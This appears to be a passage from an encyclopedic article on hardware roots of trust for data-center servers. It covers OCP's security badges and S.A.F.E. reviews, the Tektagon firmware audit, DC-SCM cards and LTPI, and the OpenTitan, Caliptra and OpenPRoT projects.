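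The proposal was still open in June 2026, and OCP had not yet adopted it. Version 1.1 remains in use. OpenPRoT's *SPDM*, part of the documentation for an open-source firmware project, requires devices to follow it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made SPDM an international standard.

### Bronze, silver and gold badges

OCP planned to show buyers which products met the requirements by awarding security badges from 2021. The Open Compute Project defined three levels when it released the documents, and the 2021 overview added detail:

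- **Bronze** required all the mandatory secure boot and attestation features, and a statement from the supplier on how the product dealt with each threat.
- **Silver** added secure updates and recovery. The supplier also had to show its source code to customers.
- **Gold** added the optional features, public source code for the root of trust, and formal certification.

The levels combined security and openness, so a well-protected device with secret source code could not get more than bronze. By 2022 OCP had decided to drop the badges. Lagar-Cavilla's slides gave two reasons, that "nobody wanted anything but gold" and that one size did not fit all products. Each new OCP specification would instead have to include its own security section.

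It is unclear whether any product ever received a badge. Lagar-Cavilla's slides name none, and the Open Compute Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* does not list a badge among the project's recognition programs.

### The Tektagon audit

A supplier could meet every requirement on paper and still write faulty code. In October 2022, AMI contributed Tektagon OpenEdition, open-source firmware for a platform root of trust, to OCP (AMI, 2022). It ran on an ASPEED security chip that works as an interposer. AMI said the firmware complied with SP 800-193 and that open code would result in high quality.

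A researcher at the security company NCC Group downloaded the code and found two classes of flaw in one afternoon. NCC Group's *LeaPFRogging PFR Implementations* (2023) describes both as memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. One class was in the code that handles messages from other components, and the other in the code that reads data from flash. Both resulted from failing to check input properly.

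An attacker who already controlled the BMC or could alter the flash might have used these flaws to attack the security chip, which was meant to stop such attackers. NCC Group judged the flash-reading flaws highly exploitable, but it worked from the source code and did not report a working attack on a real server.

NCC Group reported the flaws on October 25, 2022, a week after AMI's announcement. AMI promised fixes by the end of January 2023, then postponed them twice. A release on April 6 fixed the message-handling flaws but only some of the flash-reading ones. In July AMI said the remaining faulty functions were unused. NCC Group confirmed this on August 18 and published its account five days later. AMI did not issue CVE identifiers, which many operators use to track flaws.

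NCC Group concluded that a security feature can itself be insecure. An interposer has to interpret data from flash and messages from other chips, and an attacker may control either. Chabaud had already argued in *Setting Hardware Root-of-Trust from Edge to Cloud, and How to Use it* (2022) that adding security hardware increases a server's complexity and attack surface. Chabaud worked for the server maker Atos, which used the BMC as its platform root of trust. Atos ran the security functions in an isolated part of the BMC's processor and stored in the silicon the public keys used to check firmware.

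This argument is sound, but it does not show that servers are safer without a separate chip. A dedicated chip runs far less software than a BMC, so attackers have less code to attack. BMCs also often accept network connections, and attackers have exploited flaws in them. However, the dedicated chip controls what every other processor may run, so a flaw in it can do more damage than a flaw elsewhere.

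The audit can also be read in favor of open code. An outsider could find the flaws within a week of AMI's announcement because AMI had published the source. In a closed product, perhaps only a determined attacker would have found them. But publishing the source did not prevent the mistakes or make AMI fix them quickly. The case is better evidence for having a competent outsider review the code before release, a service that NCC Group sells.

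NCC Group did not test Cerberus or Titan, so its findings about Tektagon's code are not direct evidence of similar flaws in either.

### Independent review through S.A.F.E.

OCP began drafting a review program in 2021. It launched the program as the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) in October 2023 (Lightwave, *Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program addresses data center security issues*, 2023). The badges had depended largely on suppliers' own statements. S.A.F.E. added a review by an OCP-approved outside company, which several customers could rely on instead of each paying for their own.

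The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) defines three scopes of review. Scope 1 covers the design and source code, including memory-safety flaws like those in Tektagon. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, and scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks. The supplier fixes what it can. The reviewer then checks the fixes and signs a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the vulnerabilities with their severity. Each production version of the firmware needs its own review.

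OCP S.A.F.E. reviews do not pass or fail a product. According to Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, nothing is published unless the supplier requests it, but a supplier must publish the short report to claim OCP's endorsement. A supplier can therefore keep an embarrassing result private, and an unlisted product may still have been reviewed. In June 2026, ivision (2026) counted ten approved reviewers, including itself.

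S.A.F.E. did not specify which protections a device should have. OCP filled that gap in January 2026 with S.O.L.I.D., a set of requirements. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) makes a S.A.F.E. review and a published short report compulsory for products that follow S.O.L.I.D. It refers designers to the secure boot and attestation documents for details but sets stricter rules. Firmware signatures must use post-quantum methods, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, so RSA or ECDSA alone is not enough. Devices must also support SPDM 1.5 or later.

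Hummel also requires every server to have a dedicated root of trust, reasoning that such a chip is better hardened than a more complex component such as a BMC. OCP thus decided against the approach Atos had taken.

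## DC-SCM, OpenTitan and the arrival of Caliptra, 2019 to 2026

A dedicated root of trust has to connect to the firmware flash, the reset lines and the BMC. On a conventional server these are all on the motherboard, so an operator who wants a different security chip needs a different motherboard. OCP's members reduced this dependence by moving the chips to a removable card, the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). Separately, Google and several partners began publishing the design of a security chip, OpenTitan, for any manufacturer to build. Both approaches left the security chip outside the processor it protected. In 2022 four companies proposed Caliptra, a root of trust built into the processor.

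### Moving the chips to a card

A DC-SCM holds the BMC, the root of trust, the flash chips with the firmware for the BMC and the main processor, and often a TPM. The processor and its memory stay on a second board, which OCP calls the host processor module (HPM).

Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) gives cost as another reason for the split, besides security. Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that deliver and protect websites. The fast memory and PCIe connections in its new servers needed a processor board with at least 14 layers and expensive insulating material. The BMC's PCIe connection runs at less than a sixth of the speed, so the BMC works on a cheaper board with 8 or 10 layers. Moving the BMC to that board also makes the expensive one smaller.

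An operator can replace the card or the processor boards separately. Cloudflare also uses a single BMC firmware image for several server models. The BMC identifies the server model and loads the matching settings, so a security fix needs only one release.

### The connector and LTPI

The Open Compute Project's *Server* describes DC-SCM as hardware behind a connector, the Datacenter Secure Control Interface. OCP specifies this connector by the function of each pin. The connector has 168 contacts. According to the OpenPOWER Foundation, which promotes IBM's POWER processors, 28 of them come from a section that OCP had already defined for network cards. The contacts carry power, USB, PCIe and other connections, including SPI to the boot flash, so the main processor reads its first firmware across the connector.

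A server also has many slow control signals, such as those that reset a chip, indicate that the power is stable or switch on a light. A separate contact for each would soon fill the connector. Revision 2.0 of DC-SCM introduced the LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI), which carries many such signals over eight wires. LVDS, or low-voltage differential signaling, sends each signal as a voltage difference between two wires, which makes it less sensitive to interference. In each direction, LTPI uses one pair of wires for data and one for a clock.

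A programmable logic chip on each board handles its end of the link. Intel's *LVDS Tunneling Protocol and Interface (LTPI) IP User Guide* (2025) and the engineering company Antmicro describe how it works:

1. The two logic chips detect each other and choose a clock speed that both can handle.
2. They tell each other which features they support and agree on a configuration.
3. The sending chip packs the signals into frames, which are small blocks of bits. A channel that needs more bandwidth gets more bits in each frame.
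4. It sends the frames in equal time slots, and the receiving chip turns them back into separate signals.

LTPI can also carry I2C, a slow bus for sensors and other small parts. Antmicro tested this with its own card and an Intel processor board. Open-source BMC firmware on the card read the board's temperature sensors and controlled the fans through LTPI. DC-SCM is meant to let cards and boards from different companies work together like this, but Antmicro first had to modify a reference design and write new configurations for the logic chips at both ends.

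### Revisions and adoption

DC-SCM 1.0 already used this type of connector. OCP published revision 2.0 and the LTPI specification on July 27, 2022. By October 2025 the electronics manufacturer Flex (2025) was offering one card for revision 2.0 and a newer one for 2.1. OCP now lists revision 2.2 as current and has set up a subproject for DC-SCM 3.0, but has not yet published details of its scope.

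Two products can follow the same revision and still not work together, because many pins have alternative uses. One group can carry PCIe, a second LTPI link or a display signal. OCP has been narrowing the choice with common pin lists, named Type 1 and Type 2, for processor boards. Flex's newer card follows Type 1.

The trade magazine Electronic Design named Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as companies adopting DC-SCM. Lenovo's *System I/O board (DC-SCM) replacement*, which contains instructions for technicians on changing a card, is more direct evidence that the cards have reached ordinary servers.

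### How Project Argus starts a server

Cloudflare and Lenovo designed a card called Project Argus for Cloudflare's twelfth generation of servers and gave the design to OCP. As Nguyen, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0*, describe it, the card has a BMC and a separate root of trust, both from ASPEED, and a logic chip from Lattice Semiconductor that handles LTPI. The root of trust filters traffic to the flash, as Titan and Cerberus do. The server starts in this order:

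1. Power reaches the card while the circuits on the processor board are still off.
2. The root of trust loads its own firmware into internal memory, verifies the signature with a public key stored permanently in the chip, and starts.
3. It verifies the BMC's firmware and releases the BMC from reset. If the main copy fails, it tries a fallback copy. If both fail, the BMC does not start.
4. It verifies the main processor's UEFI firmware in the same way and stops holding the processor board in reset.
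5. The BMC starts and reads a record that identifies the processor board.
6. If the board is compatible, the card turns on its standby power, waits until the power is stable and lets the board leave reset.
7. The BMC permits full power, and the processor starts from the UEFI firmware on the card.

If the BMC does not recognize the board, the sequence stops at step 5 and the BMC runs with basic functions only. It keeps the fans at 80%, and an administrator can still install new BMC firmware.

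The BMC can also authenticate the processor board cryptographically at step 5, but Nguyen and colleagues make this optional. Without it, the card relies on an identification record that somebody could copy to a substitute board.

### What the standard leaves to the card's designer

OCP's DC-SCM specification ensures that a card and a processor board can connect, but it does not by itself make the card secure. Cloudflare notes that revision 2.0 left several choices to implementers, and Project Argus documents its own choice of BMC, root of trust and locking mechanism.

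*Project Tahoe DC-SCM 2.0* (Kondapalli, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) describes a card from another company, the chipmaker Axiado, on which one chip serves as BMC, root of trust and TPM. The card follows the same interface specification as Argus. An operator that replaced an Argus card with a Tahoe card would rely on a different security design, even if the processor board worked as before.

Argus also has a gap in its chain of checks because the root of trust does not verify the code in the Lattice logic chip, which handles the power and reset signals for the processor board. The logic chip has its own secure boot and a backup copy of its code. This is a reasonable defense, but it requires the operator to trust a second supplier's security mechanism.

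The root-of-trust chip runs firmware that an operator can update in the field, and NCC Group's audit of Tektagon found exploitable flaws in firmware of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the root of trust, being hardware, is "inherently immune from malware attacks".

A removable card creates a physical risk too, since anybody who takes it out gets the BMC, the root of trust and the stored firmware together. On Argus, a technician has to open the server's case to release the card. An optional switch detects when somebody opens the case, and a battery lets it record this even when the server has no power.

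### OpenTitan's public chip design

DC-SCM lets an operator change the security chip, but the chip's design may still be secret. Google announced OpenTitan on November 5, 2019, to make the design of such a chip public. Google's *OpenTitan* (2019) calls it the first open-source project for a silicon root of trust. OpenTitan has the same main purposes as Google's Titan chip but is also meant for other companies' servers, network cards, phones and laptops.

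OpenTitan is not an OCP project. The independent not-for-profit company lowRISC, based in Cambridge, England, managed it at launch. The other founding partners were Google, ETH Zurich, G+D Mobile Security, Western Digital and Nuvoton, the chipmaker that had also worked on Cerberus.

Microsoft had published Cerberus firmware for other companies' chips, while OpenTitan's partners set out to publish the logical design of the chip itself, which specifies how its circuits behave. The design includes a small processor called Ibex, circuits for cryptography, a random-number generator and defenses against attack. The project also planned to provide reference firmware, documentation and materials for testing the design.

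Google argues that publishing the design lets people find problems early. The argument is stronger for a chip than for firmware, because a manufacturer cannot patch a circuit after making it. But a buyer who reads the public design still cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches it. Each manufacturer must turn the logical design into a physical layout and then make the chip, and either step could introduce a mistake or a deliberate change.

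Google has used OpenTitan's work in its own data centers. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists OpenTitan, used in Titan chips, among the open-source projects that Google uses.

### What an external chip cannot see

An OpenTitan chip on a DC-SCM would still be outside the processor's package, the sealed housing that contains the silicon, so it would share Cerberus's weakness against attacks on the exposed wiring to the flash. Google Cloud warns that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the SPI bus, which is slow enough to make this practical. On a server with a DC-SCM, the bus also crosses a connector.

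The external chip also cannot confirm what code the processor loaded, because it measures the contents of the flash, which is the code the processor should load. Nor can it independently check settings inside the processor package, such as whether a debug interface is open. Engineers need debug interfaces to diagnose faults, but according to Google Cloud, these interfaces give deeper access to data than anything else in a server.

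These limits matter most for confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's data in memory and isolates it from the cloud company's staff and software. A customer who does not want to rely on the cloud company needs evidence from the processor that these protections are on. The cloud company controls the separate chip on the motherboard, and that chip cannot observe the protections directly.

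Cerberus already allowed for a root of trust inside each device, and some suppliers had built their own. But the industry lacked a common, public design that it could put in every large chip.

### Caliptra as a block in each chip

Microsoft, Google, AMD and NVIDIA presented Caliptra, a design for a small root of trust that chipmakers build into the silicon of a processor, graphics chip or other accelerator, at OCP's summit in October 2022. According to Russinovich, it gives the chip a cryptographic identity based on DICE, the method Cerberus also uses. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and security settings and signs the results for a verifier. Because Caliptra is inside the chip package, a device clipped onto the motherboard cannot feed it one version of the firmware and the surrounding chip another.

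The first release, version 0.5, contained only specifications. The companies promised to release the circuit design later as source code, along with firmware written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory-safety errors. They chose the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, to host this development and contributed the specifications to OCP.

A built-in root of trust is less flexible than one on a DC-SCM card. An operator can replace a card if its security chip proves faulty, but would have to replace the whole processor or accelerator if the flaw is in Caliptra's permanent circuits.

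### Titan and Caliptra in the same server

External chips were still needed after Caliptra arrived. Caliptra can measure and reject bad firmware, but a server also needs something to protect the flash and restore a damaged copy. Google uses both, with Titan in front of the boot flash and Caliptra inside processors and accelerators.

If an attacker replaces a flash chip with one that contains altered firmware, Titan should reject the code and report its measurement, and Google's control systems would then block the machine. If the attacker leaves the flash alone but changes the data on its way to the processor, the firmware may still pass Titan's check. Caliptra should catch this change because it measures the firmware from inside the processor package.

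Google also makes the release of some keys depend on Caliptra's report. A storage server has to prove its identity and the state of its firmware before it receives the keys to its data. Titan helps with recovery, and Google says its latest boards can rebuild an entire machine's firmware from one working Titan chip, over signal lines separate from the ordinary network.

The same checks address the problem Eclypsium demonstrated on IBM's cloud. When one customer returns a bare-metal server, Google restarts the whole machine and confirms its measurements before the next customer gets it.

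Google treats every connector, cable and circuit-board trace as untrusted, and warns that separating components can give attackers convenient places to intercept data. This is a reason not to rely on a removable card alone, but DC-SCM can still be suitable if the chips on both sides of the connector can authenticate each other and encrypt the data they exchange.

### Hydra and Project Kirkland

Microsoft announced two related projects alongside Caliptra. One is Hydra, a BMC that Microsoft designed with Nuvoton to restrict the BMC's access to the processor's debug functions. Project Argus, for example, has wires that let the BMC use these functions, so an intruder who controls the BMC may be able to use them too. A root of trust inside the Hydra chip monitors the rest of the BMC and controls which interfaces the BMC may use. An operator can give the BMC temporary debug access only after the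 BMC has attested its own state.

Project Kirkland protects the wires between a processor and a separate TPM. Somebody with access to those wires could otherwise copy secrets or send the TPM false measurements. Microsoft worked with Google, Intel and the chipmaker Infineon on a way to authenticate the processor to the TPM and encrypt the secrets sent between them. It requires only firmware updates, so it could help servers that already have a separate TPM.

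### Common firmware for platform roots of trust

Changing the security chip usually also means changing its firmware. OpenPRoT's *Introduction* says that suppliers often build a platform root of trust for one kind of server, with its own interfaces and protocols, which makes switching slow and expensive for customers. OpenPRoT is an open-source project that is writing common firmware for these chips, also in Rust, and an OCP specification for it. A layer of hardware-specific code at the bottom lets the same attestation, update and recovery services run on chips from different manufacturers.

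One of its goals is a standard connector on the DC-SCM for a separate small card that holds the root of trust. An operator could then replace the root of trust without replacing the BMC.

OpenPRoT supports the interposer arrangement that Titan and Cerberus use, but in its preferred arrangement for most servers, the processor reads directly from one of two flash chips, which the root of trust selects with a switch. Updates in this arrangement follow an A/B scheme like Titan's. Reading the flash directly avoids the limit on bus speed that had troubled Google's engineers. However, the root of trust no longer examines each command to the flash, so the design depends more on write protection in the flash chips.

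The specification is at version 0.5 and unfinished. Its sections on how the root of trust and connected devices should withstand and recover from attacks are still blank. It also allows SPDM 1.2, which is too old for OCP's S.O.L.I.D. requirements.
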